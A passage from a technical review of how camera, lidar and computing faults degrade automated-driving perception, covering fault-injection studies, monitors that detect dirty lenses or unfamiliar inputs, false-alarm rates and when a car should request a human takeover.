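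The undamaged car had four collisions in its 150 runs. It had five with one dead pixel and six with banding. The most harmful settings were a completely black image, strong blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens. Some runs on straight roads succeeded even with the black image, because the car drove blindly ahead and nothing was in its way.

Most collisions occurred in turns. The damaged image was often still good enough for the network to avoid a vehicle directly ahead, but not to work out a path round a corner. Some runs failed without a collision, because the car stopped for another vehicle and never set off again.

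A broken lens was among the worst faults for driving, although most cracks barely affected the detectors. The two tests are not directly comparable because the driving test used one crack pattern, a much coarser image and a different network. A crack also stays in the same place in every frame, so its effect on steering may build up in a way that tests on separate photographs cannot measure.

### Cars that combine camera and lidar

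A second sensor should compensate for some of this damage. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Tian, Ding and colleagues tested how much it compensates. Their tool, FADE, injects 16 types of camera fault and 8 types of lidar fault into Baidu's Apollo. They call internal damage an "active" fault and outside interference, such as snow on the lens, a "passive" one.

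FADE runs each scenario twice, once with working sensors and once with the fault. It counts a safety violation only if the car completed the scenario safely without the fault. A violation can be a collision, blocking other traffic, speeding, running a red light or failing to reach the destination. A genetic algorithm then varies the fault, such as the size and position of an obstruction, and keeps the versions that make the driving riskier.

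The researchers tested each fault in 100 scenarios and repeated the whole experiment ten times. The same kind of fault had very different effects on the two sensors.

| Fault | Average violations, camera | Average violations, lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor knocked to a different angle | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor shifted to a different position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

Every lidar fault caused more violations than any camera fault. The mildest lidar fault, electrical noise in some of the scan lines, caused 51, while the worst camera fault, a broken lens, caused 34.2. Dust, mist and internal dirt on the camera caused fewer than two each. Apollo takes distances and shapes mainly from the lidar and uses the camera mostly to classify objects, so tilting the camera has little effect. In a car that estimates distance from the camera alone, the same tilt could shift a lorry's estimated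 position by tens of metres.

Tian and colleagues also found a sensor fault that changed how Apollo classified an object. When the camera's colour balance shifted towards red, Apollo identified green traffic lights as red and stopped at the junction. When it shifted towards yellow, Apollo identified yellow lights as green and drove through.

Most of the tests damaged one sensor at a time, but a single condition can affect both the camera and the lidar. Strong light overexposed the camera and overwhelmed the lidar's detectors at the same time, so neither could make up for what the other had lost, and violations rose significantly.

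The researchers then recreated some of the simulated violations with a real vehicle running Apollo. They covered part of the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, tilted or moved the lidar, and shone a powerful flashlight at the sensors. They used cardboard boxes to represent other road users.

On average, 60% of the simulated violations from a covered lens recurred on the real vehicle, as did 62% of those from confetti, about 80% of those from a moved or tilted lidar, and 92% of those from strong light. These percentages measure how well the simulator's results carried over. They aren't crash rates, because the researchers chose only cases that had already gone wrong in simulation.

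FADE's counts also come from faults that an algorithm tuned to be harmful. The researchers found fewer violations when they chose the faults' details at random, so a randomly placed crack would probably do less damage than the count of 34.2 suggests.

### A common catalogue of sensor faults

Studies of this kind are hard to combine, because each has its own list of faults and few include radar. Possenti and colleagues propose a shared classification that covers cameras, lidar and radar. It sorts faults by where they originate:

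- *Hardware faults* are damage, wear or electrical malfunction in the sensor, such as a cracked lens or a weakening laser.
- *Environmental faults* come from outside, such as fog, mud or interference from another car's lidar.
- *Calibration faults* are errors in a sensor's alignment or settings.
- *Software faults* occur in the sensor's own built-in programs, for example when data arrive late or not at all.
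- *Synergistic faults* are combinations, such as a crack that lets moisture into the lens, where the condensation then scatters light along the crack.

A calibration fault can be particularly hard to notice because each sensor looks healthy by itself while its measurements drift out of agreement with the others'. The synergistic faults in the catalogue are plausible pairings of single faults, not failures observed on the road.

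The classification comes with a free toolkit of 94 routines for injecting faults: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Faults that vary in strength have four severity levels, from mild to extreme. For example, one routine delays camera images by one, two, four or eight frames. At ten frames per second, the extreme setting delays each image by 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 24 metres.

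The toolkit labels every damaged frame with the fault's category, severity and affected part. Researchers can use these labels to check whether a diagnostic method found the right cause, which is difficult with ordinary driving data because nobody knows the true cause.

Possenti and colleagues illustrated the routines on single frames from each type of sensor, and for some lidar and radar examples they picked the random pattern with the most visible effect. They did not run an object detector or a driving system on the damaged data, so the work contains no measured failure rates. The classification also excludes model errors and faults in the computer that runs the network.

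### How one flipped bit can hide an object

Radiation, heat or an ageing chip can flip a single bit in one of a neural network's stored weights. How much this matters depends on which bit changes. In the common 32-bit format, one bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent *E*, and 23 give a fraction *F* between 0 and 1. The value is

± (1 + *F*) × 2^(*E* − 127)

A weight of 0.5 has *F* = 0 and *E* = 126, which is 01111110 in binary. The table shows how four different bit flips would change the weight.

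| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Last bit of the fraction | 0.50000006 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Last bit of the exponent | 1.0 |
| First bit of the exponent | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

The first of these changes is harmless. The last multiplies the weight by 2^128. For a typical weight between −1 and 1, one of the 32 bits has this effect, so about 3% of flips would hit it if every bit were equally likely to flip. Many in-car computers instead store weights as 8-bit integers, where one flip can change a weight by at most half of the available range.

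A flipped bit in a weight does not necessarily crash the program, because the altered weight is still a valid number that the computer can multiply by. An image-processing network typically applies the same weight at every position in the image, so one flipped bit can distort a whole layer of features. If the sums then grow too large, an object's confidence score can become a special value called "not a number". Any test of whether that score exceeds 0.5 is false, so the software discards the object's bounding box and keeps running with the object missing from its list.

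An error in the stored weights lasts until the computer reloads them. Error-correcting memory can repair a single flipped bit in a stored word, but it cannot always repair several.

In a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, Munir (2026) measured such effects on YOLOP, a network that detects objects, marks the drivable part of the road and traces lane lines in one pass. Munir mainly added random noise of controlled strength to the weights and used bit flips as a second method. The noise followed five patterns, because a hardware fault can corrupt a single value or a group of neighbouring values.

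Munir tested 385 of the 204,000 possible configurations for each pattern, enough to estimate the share of harmful configurations to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Damage to a whole row of weights, or in a spreading pattern called "shattered glass", did significantly more harm than damage at a single point. The damage affected predicted lane lines most and the confidence scores of detected objects comparatively little. The outputs mostly became distorted or displaced rather than vanishing abruptly.

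When confidence scores stay high while the lane lines move, the failure is silent and a monitor gets little warning. The sample of 385 configurations is also too small to reveal much about rare but dangerous cases. If one configuration in a thousand hid every pedestrian, a sample of that size would miss all such configurations about 68% of the time.

### Injecting the error instead of the fault

The planner receives a list of objects regardless of what went wrong earlier in the system. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) therefore bypasses the sensors and the network and alters this list directly. It calls the resulting false perceptions "hallucinations", by analogy with chatbots' plausible but false statements.

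The researchers simulated a self-driving car that had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five cars with right of way approached at up to 54 km/h. They ran the simulation 8,695 times without injected errors and 9,661 times with the injection software switched on. About 1% of the runs without injected errors ended in a collision. With the software on, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high.

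| Injected error | Odds of collision compared with no injection |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle disappears | 5.20 |
| A whole region becomes invisible | 4.92 |
| All positions rotate by a fixed angle | 2.52 |
| A non-existent vehicle appears | 2.23 |
| The list arrives late | 1.81 |
| All distances are wrong by the same proportion | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

The size or direction of an error could matter more than its type. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, while one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Rotating the positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, but no rotation to the left changed them significantly. The researchers attribute this difference to the junction's layout, in which all the traffic came from the left.

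Errors that could last for the whole run raised the odds by a factor of 3.86, compared with 2.34 for errors that flickered on and off. The real difference is probably larger, because on average about 82% of the runs in the "permanent" condition contained no error. The software decided once at the start of each of these runs whether to inject the error, with a probability between 1% and 50%.

Nascimento and colleagues also report that injecting false perceptions reduced the smallest gap between the cars from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. Something other than the false perceptions may have caused much of this reduction, because it was 1.62 metres when the probability of an error was 1% and 1.52 metres when it was 25%. The rise in collision odds is easier to attribute to the false perceptions, because it was significant only at probabilities of 10% and above.

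This design cannot test whether the cause of an error affects the outcome, because it removes the cause from the experiment. It rests on the assumption that the planner reacts only to the list. If a lorry is missing from the list for two seconds, the car should behave the same way whether a crack, a flipped bit or an unfamiliar trailer caused the omission.

The cause still matters indirectly because it affects which objects disappear and for how long. A crack lasts for the whole journey, while glare may pass in a few seconds.

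### From synthetic damage to real roads

The average scores in these experiments depend on which damage the researchers chose to simulate. The raindrop result comes from five overlay images, and a different five could have given a much better or worse score. Possenti and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated their four severity levels against damaged sensors. "Severe" window contamination may therefore mean more or less dirt than a car collects in a winter week, and it may not be comparable to a "severe" hardware fault. They advise treating the toolkit's results as evidence of how sensitive a system is, not as safety figures.

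Even perfectly realistic fault injection would measure only what happens once a fault is present, not how often each fault occurs. In FADE's tests, a tilted lidar caused nearly three times as many violations as a broken camera lens. But if broken lenses were 100 times as common on the road as tilted lidars, they would cause about 36 times as many violations in total. The frequency of each fault has to come from the records of deployed vehicles.

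## Tests of monitors that look for blocked cameras and mistaken models

Unlike researchers who inject a fault themselves, a car on the road has no correct answer to check against, so it depends on monitors to detect problems. Engineers have mostly built separate monitors for sensors and for neural networks. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, argue that a network's errors differ fundamentally from other faults, because a network can fail simply when an input is unlike its training data. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey of methods for finding unusual objects and scenes, excludes sensor anomalies. Most tests therefore measure whether a monitor detects one kind of problem, not whether it can tell a dirty lens from a mistaken network.

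### Finding dirt on a lens

Dirt on a lens is usually too close to be in focus, so it appears as a blurred patch with little texture or colour. The US patent *Vehicle camera lens obstruction* (May 2026) describes software that searches a single image for such patches and maps them. The method relies on the ground and surroundings having plenty of texture, which fresh snow or a plain wall may not have.

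The software makes a second map while the car is moving. It uses wheel speed and steering angle to predict how an object, such as a rock behind the car, should move through the image. If the rock vanishes too early, something on the lens may be hiding it. If several objects vanish at the same spot, a blockage there becomes more likely. The final result is a weighted average of the two maps.

Once a monitor detects a blocked lens, the car can spray or wipe it. The car can also stop that camera from triggering automatic braking. This prevents braking for a splash of mud, but the car loses that protection until the lens is clean. Some production cars, including Tesla's, already run software that detects degraded camera images.

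Testing a dirt detector requires images of dirty lenses. *SoilingNet* (2019) introduced the first public set, part of the WoodScape collection from the car-parts supplier Valeo. The SoilingNet set has 76,448 images, of which 5,000 are public. Annotators marked each region of an image as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) added Dirty WoodScape, a set of images with artificial dirt from a generative network.

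In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) trained nine networks to assign each pixel one of these classes. The best classified 94.0% of pixels correctly. An earlier Valeo network that classified blocks of 4 × 4 pixels scored 87.4%, but the scores are not directly comparable because Valeo used the full set of images.

Beránek and colleagues also found problems in the public data. The images come in runs of seven or eight from the same scene, and the official split put parts of the same run in both the training and test sets. A network could therefore score well by remembering the scene, so the researchers made a new split that keeps each run together. They also checked the labels by hand and found 685 images with clear errors, 519 with ambiguous labels and about 1,375 with inconsistent ones, which together make up about half of the public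 images.

Pixel accuracy is also a poor measure of false alarms. Dirt covers about 61% of the pixels in the public images, far more than on a typical car. Researchers would need many hours of ordinary driving to measure how often a detector raises an alarm when the lens is clean.

### From detecting a blockage to naming it

ClearSightNet, a network Abhishek Bajpayee describes on NVIDIA's developer blog, marks fully blocked areas of a camera image in red and partly blocked areas in green, then calculates the percentage of the image affected. Based on this percentage, the car can refuse to start automated driving, suggest that the driver clean the lens or windscreen, or give the camera less weight. The colours show how badly each area is blocked but don't identify the cause.

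Wan, Keen and colleagues (2025), in *VALISENS*, trained classifiers to identify problems including bad weather, blockage by dirt, ice or fogging, and permanent defects in the image sensor. The training images came from public driving data, recordings from reliability tests, and faults that they induced physically. The most accurate classifier was right 97.2% of the time and took 9.2 milliseconds per image. They chose another, which was right 96.7% of the time and took 10 milliseconds, because it performed better on unfamiliar datasets.

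This monitor can distinguish some sensor faults from sensing limitations, but it has no class for model errors. If the image is clean but the network misses a lorry, the correct output is that the camera is healthy. Wan and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate or the delay between the start of a fault and the alarm, and the 10 milliseconds is only the computing time.

A separate road test measured how much a damaged or blocked lens affected an object detector. The detector's mean average precision, which averages the precision score over the object classes, fell from 0.65 with a clear lens to 0.54 with a broken one and 0.28 with a leaf over part of the lens. Each condition had only 50 to 60 samples.

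### Sharpness, exposure and overall camera health

Simple arithmetic can also reveal a poor image. A sharpness measure compares the brightness of neighbouring pixels. At the edge of a lorry, brightness might jump from 50 to 200, a difference of 150, but blur that spreads the edge evenly over five steps reduces each difference to 30. An exposure measure counts the pixels that are completely black or white. Fog and a badly focused lens both reduce sharpness, so low sharpness alone does not distinguish a sensing limitation from a sensor fault.

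*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses measures like these to explain when an object detector becomes unreliable. Its monitor learns rules from 6,127 driving images and the detector's results on them. The rules are fuzzy, meaning that a condition such as "low contrast" can be partly true, and they can link an error to rain, darkness or blur. But a monitor based on image conditions can do little to explain errors like one in the training examples, a misperception on a highway in clear daytime weather, in an image that was neither blurry nor low in contrast.

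*Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, 2026) estimates the severity of twelve kinds of image degradation and combines them into one health score. It multiplies their effects, so one severe problem can dominate the score. In a simplified version, each problem would multiply the score by one minus its severity. A lens that was 90% blocked but had no other problem would then score 0.1, whereas averaging the twelve conditions would give 0.925, which would look healthy. Aher's score outperformed general image-quality measures, the detector's own confidence and an out-of-distribution baseline. The twelve separate severities, unlike the combined score, help to identify the problem.

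*Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) describes a camera-tampering detector that attaches diagnostic data to every alarm. Its design prioritizes calculations that engineers can audit and fewer false alarms over maximum classification power. Detection is easier with a fixed security camera than with a car's camera, because the background changes much less.

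### Checking alignment and timing

A camera knocked out of position can still produce a sharp image. Engineers can detect the misalignment by projecting the lidar's points into the camera image and checking whether the outlines match. If the image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, turning the camera by half a degree shifts objects near the centre by about 15 pixels.

Patsnap, a patent-data company, describes a Mobileye design that matches lidar reflections to objects the camera has identified. A failed match may mean that the sensors are out of alignment or that perception has failed. The pattern of mismatches can help distinguish the two, because misalignment shifts lamp posts, parked cars and lorries together, while a model error may affect only one of them.

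Late camera images can look like misalignment between the camera and the lidar. If the image is 0.1 seconds older than the lidar scan, a lorry crossing at 15 metres per second appears 1.5 metres out of place. When the car is standing still, a timing error displaces only moving objects, while misalignment also displaces parked ones.

The usual timing check attaches the capture time to every frame and compares it with a shared clock. At ten frames per second, a gap of 0.3 seconds means two frames are missing. But faulty software could put new timestamps on an old image, so the monitor should also compare the pixels of successive frames. Random sensor noise makes two successive raw images very unlikely to be identical.

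Sensors can also drift slowly. Wan and colleagues put cameras through a standard ageing test with repeated heating and cooling, and found no significant loss of sharpness or calibration. They therefore designed their monitor for faults with an immediate effect. Possenti and colleagues cite other work on how vibration and heat can change a sensor's position relative to the rest of the car. They also describe a method that uses radar as a reference to find alignment errors in the camera and lidar. This method assumes that the radar has no fault.

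### Do detectors of unfamiliar inputs also react to dirty lenses?

An out-of-distribution detector measures how unusual an input is compared with the training data. One common version records the network's internal activity for each training image. For a new image, it finds the training images with the most similar activity and calculates the distance to them. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

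Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, tested whether such detectors respond to image damage. They added noise, blur, artificial weather and other corruptions, at five levels of severity, to copies of ordinary photographs from COCO, a public collection. Their score, the AUROC, is the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen damaged image as more abnormal than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 50%.

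| Monitor | Mildest damage | Severest damage |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to similar training images | 65.9% | 78.9% |
| Comparison of activation patterns | 64.4% | 86.2% |
| Object detector's confidence | 52.9% | 77.7% |
| Becker and colleagues' degradation measure | 88.6% | 97.1% |

Out-of-distribution detectors therefore react to damaged images, but not reliably. The evidence for dirty lenses is indirect, because the image corruptions in the tests did not reproduce mud or cracks. Becker and colleagues warn that these detectors can flag a clean image of an unfamiliar scene and miss a damaged image of a familiar one.

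Their own method learns to respond to an image's condition rather than its content. During training, a small additional network receives different photographs with the same damage and learns to represent them with similar lists of numbers. The monitor then measures how far a new image's list is from the average for clean images. Without retraining, it scored between 94.2% and 98.5% on artificially damaged driving images from KITTI.

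The method did worse on real weather, scoring from 64% to 91% on images of heavy rain, heavy snow and dense fog. Adding artificial weather to the training raised the range to between 72% and 97%. Images with the same type of damage formed clusters, so the method might be able to identify the type, but the alarm uses only the distance from clean images. A model error on a clean image would therefore not trigger it.

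### Uncertainty and disagreement

The detector's own confidence was barely better than guessing on mildly damaged images. The network gives confidence scores only to objects it detects, so if fog hides every vehicle, it may output no boxes, and there would be no low scores to reveal a problem.

Some researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training examples. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates both with a network that outputs an amount of evidence *α* for each class. The probability of a class is its evidence divided by the total evidence for all classes. Aleatoric uncertainty rises as the highest class probability falls, and epistemic uncertainty is the number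 of classes divided by the total evidence.

For a traffic light that is either red or not red, illustrative values might be:

| Evidence for red | Evidence for not red | Highest probability | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When both values are 50, the network has plenty of evidence, but it conflicts, as might happen with a noisy image of a familiar light. When both are 1, the network has almost no evidence, as might happen with something absent from its training. This difference could help distinguish poor data from an unfamiliar object, although thick mud could also leave a network with little evidence. Kimbrell and colleagues used uncertainty from conflicting evidence for traffic lights and uncertainty from lack of evidence for obstacles, so they did not test whether comparing the two can separate these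 causes.

*Beyond Confidence* (2025) describes a system that withholds a prediction when its uncertainty is too high. It uses conformal prediction, a method that sets thresholds from labelled examples so that the output includes the right answer a chosen share of the time. As conditions became more severe, the share of predictions it withheld rose from 13.5% to 63.4%. Its output still included the right answer more than 90% of the time, or more than 84.5% for lidar. However, a withheld prediction does not show what made the conditions bad.

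*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) compares two different perception models instead. In a car-park test, a Volkswagen ID.3 approached a poster that the two models interpreted differently, and the monitor raised an alarm when the poster entered the car's safety zone. Because the monitor compared only two models, the alarm did not show which one was wrong. A separate monitor flagged a familiar type of object behaving in an unfamiliar way. After the researchers retrained the perception model on the recorded scene, the alarm no longer occurred in that scene, but this is weak evidence about how the model would handle others.

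### Training a second network to predict errors

Introspection means checking a perception network for errors while it runs. Yatbaz and colleagues include confidence checks, comparisons between algorithms and methods that learn from past mistakes. To build a monitor that learns from mistakes, engineers record when the perception network fails and train a second network to recognise similar situations. The second network may use the sensor data, the perception network's internal activity, the perception network's output or a combination of these.

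*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022), a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich and BMW, applied this idea to a complete driving system. The training data were recorded driving sequences with and without disengagements, which are events where the system could not continue and a human had to resolve the situation. A monitor that used the car's speed, steering and other motion data predicted failures with 78.8% accuracy. Accuracy was 79.6% with planned paths, 85.1% with camera images, and 89.1% with all three together.

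The combined monitor still predicted over 86% of failures seven seconds before a disengagement, with a false-alarm rate just under 15%. Its early warnings do not identify the cause, because Kuhn counts any situation that the system cannot handle as a failure, whichever component is responsible.

Kuhn also trained monitors for individual parts of the system. One predicts, up to half a second ahead, which pixels the image-processing network will misclassify. Others estimate each sensor's reliability so that the fusion module can give more weight to the more reliable ones. This improved an object detector's performance by 4.6%. The sensor monitors come closer to isolating faults, but a low score for the camera could still come from mud, glare or a weakness in the network that processes its images.

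*Introspective Perception through Identifying Blur, Light Direction, and Angle-of-View* notes that introspective systems usually do not identify the reason for a failure. It proposes a system that checks for blur, a change in the direction of the light and a change in the viewing angle as possible reasons. The paper applies it to a robot that removes blocks from a scene, a much more controlled setting than a road.

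### Why a low false-alarm rate can still mean constant alarms

*Lost in Fog* (2026) tests a monitor for driving models that produce a written explanation along with a planned path. The monitor compares a model's explanations for the clean and noisy versions of an image and raises an alarm if they differ. With mild noise, it caught 78.7% of unsafe events and raised false alarms on 4.1% of normal samples. A real car has no clean copy of a noisy image, so the researchers suggest comparing explanations from successive frames instead.

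If a monitor that could run in a car achieved the same rates while checking ten frames per second, it would check 36,000 frames an hour and would be expected to raise 1,476 false alarms (36,000 × 0.041).

| False-alarm rate per frame | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|
| 4.1% | 1,476 |
| 0.1% | 36 |
| 0.0028% | 1 |

With eight cameras and a separate monitor for each, these numbers would be eight times as high. False alarms often occur in consecutive frames, because a confusing shadow may stay in view. A driver would then notice fewer but longer alarms.

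Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several suspicious frames in a row. If frames were independent, requiring three would cut false alarms from 1,476 to about 2.5 per hour. But the probability of flagging all of the first three frames of a real problem would be only 0.787³, or 49%, and the alarm would come 0.2 seconds later. The rule also doesn't prevent a false alarm when a shadow causes the monitor to flag twenty frames in a row.

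A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss most damaged images if false alarms must be rare. Becker and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 97.1% on the most severely damaged images. If the scores for clean and damaged images followed bell curves of equal width, the method would catch about 64% of the damaged images at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only about 9% at a threshold strict enough for one false alarm per hour.

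Less frequent checks can also produce many false alarms. If Kuhn's monitor made one prediction every ten seconds, a 15% false-alarm rate would mean 54 false alarms per hour of driving.

Dirt on a lens is easier to detect than a lorry the model has missed, because the monitor has more time. Mud may stay on a lens for hours, so a monitor can combine evidence from hundreds of frames before signalling that the lens needs cleaning. It may have only a second or two to catch a missed lorry.

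### Sorting problems by cause

Some designs try to identify the general source of a problem. *Perception Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a patent application from the self-driving lorry company TuSimple, uses one framework to sort problems in camera images into three groups:

- *Lens anomalies* include water, dirt and overexposure.
- *Environment anomalies* are unfamiliar changes in the surroundings.
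- *Object anomalies* are unknown objects.

The system passes the result on so that the car can change its behaviour. The groups do not match the causes exactly, because dirt is a sensor problem while overexposure can be a sensing limitation in a working camera. They also do not clearly cover a familiar lorry that the network misses in a clear image, or a computer that keeps processing an old frame.

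Engineers could get a similar classification by combining monitors. If the out-of-distribution score is high but the image-damage score is low, the scene probably contains an unfamiliar object. If both scores are high, the damage may explain the unusual input. If both are low but the camera and lidar disagree, the network may have made an error on a familiar scene, or the lidar may be wrong.

More specific cues can narrow down the cause, but each has exceptions. For instance, dried mud stays in the same place in the image, while water and foam move (*Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, 2022).

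| Cue | Likely cause | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A mark stays fixed in the image while the scene moves | Dirt or damage on the lens | Water on the lens moves; low sun ahead can stay in one place on a straight road |
| One camera has a problem and its neighbours do not | Sensor fault in that camera | Sun may shine into only one camera; road spray can dirty several at once |
| Errors affect only one type of object | Model error | Blur and darkness hide small objects first; a colour fault may affect only traffic lights |
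| All objects shift in the same direction relative to the lidar | Misaligned camera or lidar | A delayed image can cause a similar shift when the car turns |
| The image stays identical while the wheels turn | Frozen camera feed | Heavy image processing can make a dark or featureless scene look almost unchanged |
| The mistake disappears when another computer processes the same image | Computing fault | Small differences in software or rounding can change a borderline result |
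| The image improves when the car leaves fog or glare | Sensing limitation | Condensation on the lens may clear at the same time |

### Correcting mistakes with commonsense rules

Kimbrell and colleagues try to correct some perception errors without first finding their cause. Their system applies written rules about how drivers normally behave. If vehicles are crossing the junction ahead, the light facing the car is probably red. If several vehicles change lanes at the same place with no junction nearby, an obstacle may be blocking the road. When a rule contradicts the neural network, the system uses the rule's conclusion.

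The researchers tested the rules in the CARLA driving simulator. In one rainy recording, the network alone detected 14% of the red lights that applied to the car, while the network combined with the rules detected 99%. Across eight recordings, the rules raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5 to 56 percentage points, to final values between 41% and 85%.

The system also identified every obstruction in four recordings, while the network alone identified between 23% and 93%. But every frame in these recordings contained an obstruction, so the test could not reveal false alarms.

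In other tests, the system applied the rules only when the network's uncertainty was high. When noise was added to the traffic-light detector, the rules raised accuracy from 61–79% to 83–96%. A harder test used animals on the road that were absent from the network's training data. The network alone detected none, but the combined system detected them in 29% of the relevant frames in one town and 33% in another, with no false alarms. Because such frames were rare, overall accuracy was still about 95% in both towns.

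The rules can be useful whether rain, noise or a gap in the training caused the error, but they need reliable information about other vehicles. The system gets this information from the car's own cameras, so a blockage could hide both an obstacle and the cars steering around it. The system also looks for at least two vehicles doing the same thing within 20 seconds, which it can't observe on an empty road.

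## When the system should ask a human to take over

When a monitor raises an alarm, the car can carry on, slow down, send a takeover request, or perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is a stop or other safe action without human help. The best option depends on what is wrong, how long it will last and how soon the driver could respond. A takeover request is not always the cautious choice, because it gives control to someone who may have been reading a moment earlier.

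### Comparing the expected harm

The expected harm of an action *a* is

H(*a*) = Σᵢ *pᵢ* × *q*(*a*, *i*) × *s*(*a*, *i*) + *k*(*a*)

The sum covers every state *i* that the car might be in, such as "the lens is muddy", "the network has missed a lorry" or "nothing is wrong". The terms are:

- *pᵢ*, the probability of that state, given the evidence from the monitors
- *q*, the probability of a crash if the car takes action *a* in that state
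- *s*, the severity of that crash, which falls as speed falls
- *k*, the harm that the action causes by itself, for example when traffic runs into the back of a slow car

A takeover request has two possible outcomes, so its harm is a weighted average. If *m* is the probability that the driver takes over within the time budget, then

H(request) = *m* × H(human drives) + (1 − *m*) × H(automatic stop)

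The table applies this to two causes, using invented numbers. A severity of 1 is a typical crash at motorway speed, and the figures are harm per 10,000 occasions.

| Action | Muddy lens, 30 minutes of driving left | Low sun for five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 200 | 10 |
| Slow down | 60 | 2 |
| Request a takeover | 5.7 | 11.2 |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | 40 | 40 |

With the muddy lens, driving on for half an hour leads to a crash 2% of the time. Slowing down halves the probability and severity of a crash, but half an hour at low speed adds 10 units of risk from traffic behind. Since the mud will stay on the lens, the car can give the driver plenty of notice. If 98% of drivers take over, with a harm of 5 units each, and the car stops in its lane for the other 2%, with a harm of 40 units each, the expected harm of a request is 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 40 = 5.7 units.

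In the low-sun case, the crash risk from carrying on is only 0.1%, and slowing down for a few seconds removes most of it. Asking the driver to take over does more harm than carrying on, because only 90% of drivers respond in time, and they look up into the same sun, which has a harm of 8 units.

The car often won't know which of these causes it is dealing with, but it doesn't need to be certain. With these numbers, asking the human to take over is better than slowing down once the probability of mud exceeds about 14%. Slowing down has little downside, so the car can also do that first and improve its diagnosis by checking whether the bright or blurred patch is still there five seconds later.

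A model error that no monitor reacts to is different. Suppose the network has missed a lorry in a clear image, and the car's software puts the probability of such a miss at one in a million. The expected harm of carrying on then appears to be 0.01 units, so the car carries on and hits the lorry. The software made the comparison correctly but used a wrong probability.

If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as slowing down, and slowing down prevents it, then slowing down is worthwhile whenever the probability of a missed lorry exceeds one in 10,000. A detector that drops a lorry with a score of 0.4 therefore discards evidence that the planner could have used. A score of 0.4 is not the same as a 40% probability, and a car that slowed for every weak detection might slow constantly. But the system can use a lower threshold for easing off the accelerator than for adding an object to its list of detections.

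### Why the request cannot wait for an obstacle

A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes at *b* after a delay *t* needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*b*

Suppose fog cuts visibility to 75 metres while the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about 64 metres. That leaves 11 metres, or about 0.4 seconds, to detect an obstacle, warn the driver and wait for a reaction. If these steps take 2.5 seconds, the car covers the whole 75 metres before braking and hits the obstacle at full speed.

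Solving the equation for speed gives the fastest speed at which the car can stop within the distance it can see:

*v* = √(*b*²*t*² + 2*bd*) − *bt*

With 75 metres of visibility and a 2.5-second delay, the safe speed is about 19 metres per second, or 70 km/h. The table gives safe speeds for other conditions.

| Visibility | 0.5-second delay (automatic braking) | 2.5-second delay | 10-second delay |
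|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 153 km/h | 114 km/h | 49 km/h |
| 100 m | 123 km/h | 86 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 75 m | 105 km/h | 70 km/h | 26 km/h |
| 50 m | 83 km/h | 51 km/h | 17 km/h |

These speeds assume a dry road. If a wet road limits braking to 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 90 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, so it would hit an obstacle 75 metres away even if it braked immediately.

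The system must therefore ask the driver to take over when it loses visibility, without waiting for an obstacle to appear. The car should also start slowing down then, since it may have to deal with an obstacle itself before the driver is ready. Slowing from 30 to 19 metres per second at a moderate 3 metres per second squared takes less than four seconds.

An automatic system could safely drive through fog at the 105 km/h in the 0.5-second column only if its sensors detected the obstacle as soon as it came within 75 metres, and fog makes that doubtful. A lower speed leaves room for a late detection.

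### How much notice to give

A takeover request can come too early. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers and found that outcomes improve as the time budget rises above the time the driver needs, but get worse if the budget becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may treat an early request as a false alarm and ignore it.

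Liang and colleagues propose that the car set the time budget for each takeover by predicting how long the driver will need in that situation and adding a buffer. An average would be a poor basis for the prediction, because some drivers take much longer than the 2.72-second average across studies. Designers also cannot use the inverted U to determine how many seconds are too many, because it is a qualitative pattern.

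The cause of the problem limits how much notice the car can give. It can warn the driver well in advance about mud on a lens or a motorway exit where automated driving must end. It can give almost no notice of sudden glare, and none of a failure it doesn't detect.

If every alarm from a monitor like Kuhn's led to a takeover request, the false alarms would soon cause drivers to stop responding. This would lower *m* and make genuine requests less useful. Weak evidence can justify slowing down slightly, but a takeover request needs stronger evidence.

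### Early attempts to learn when to hand over

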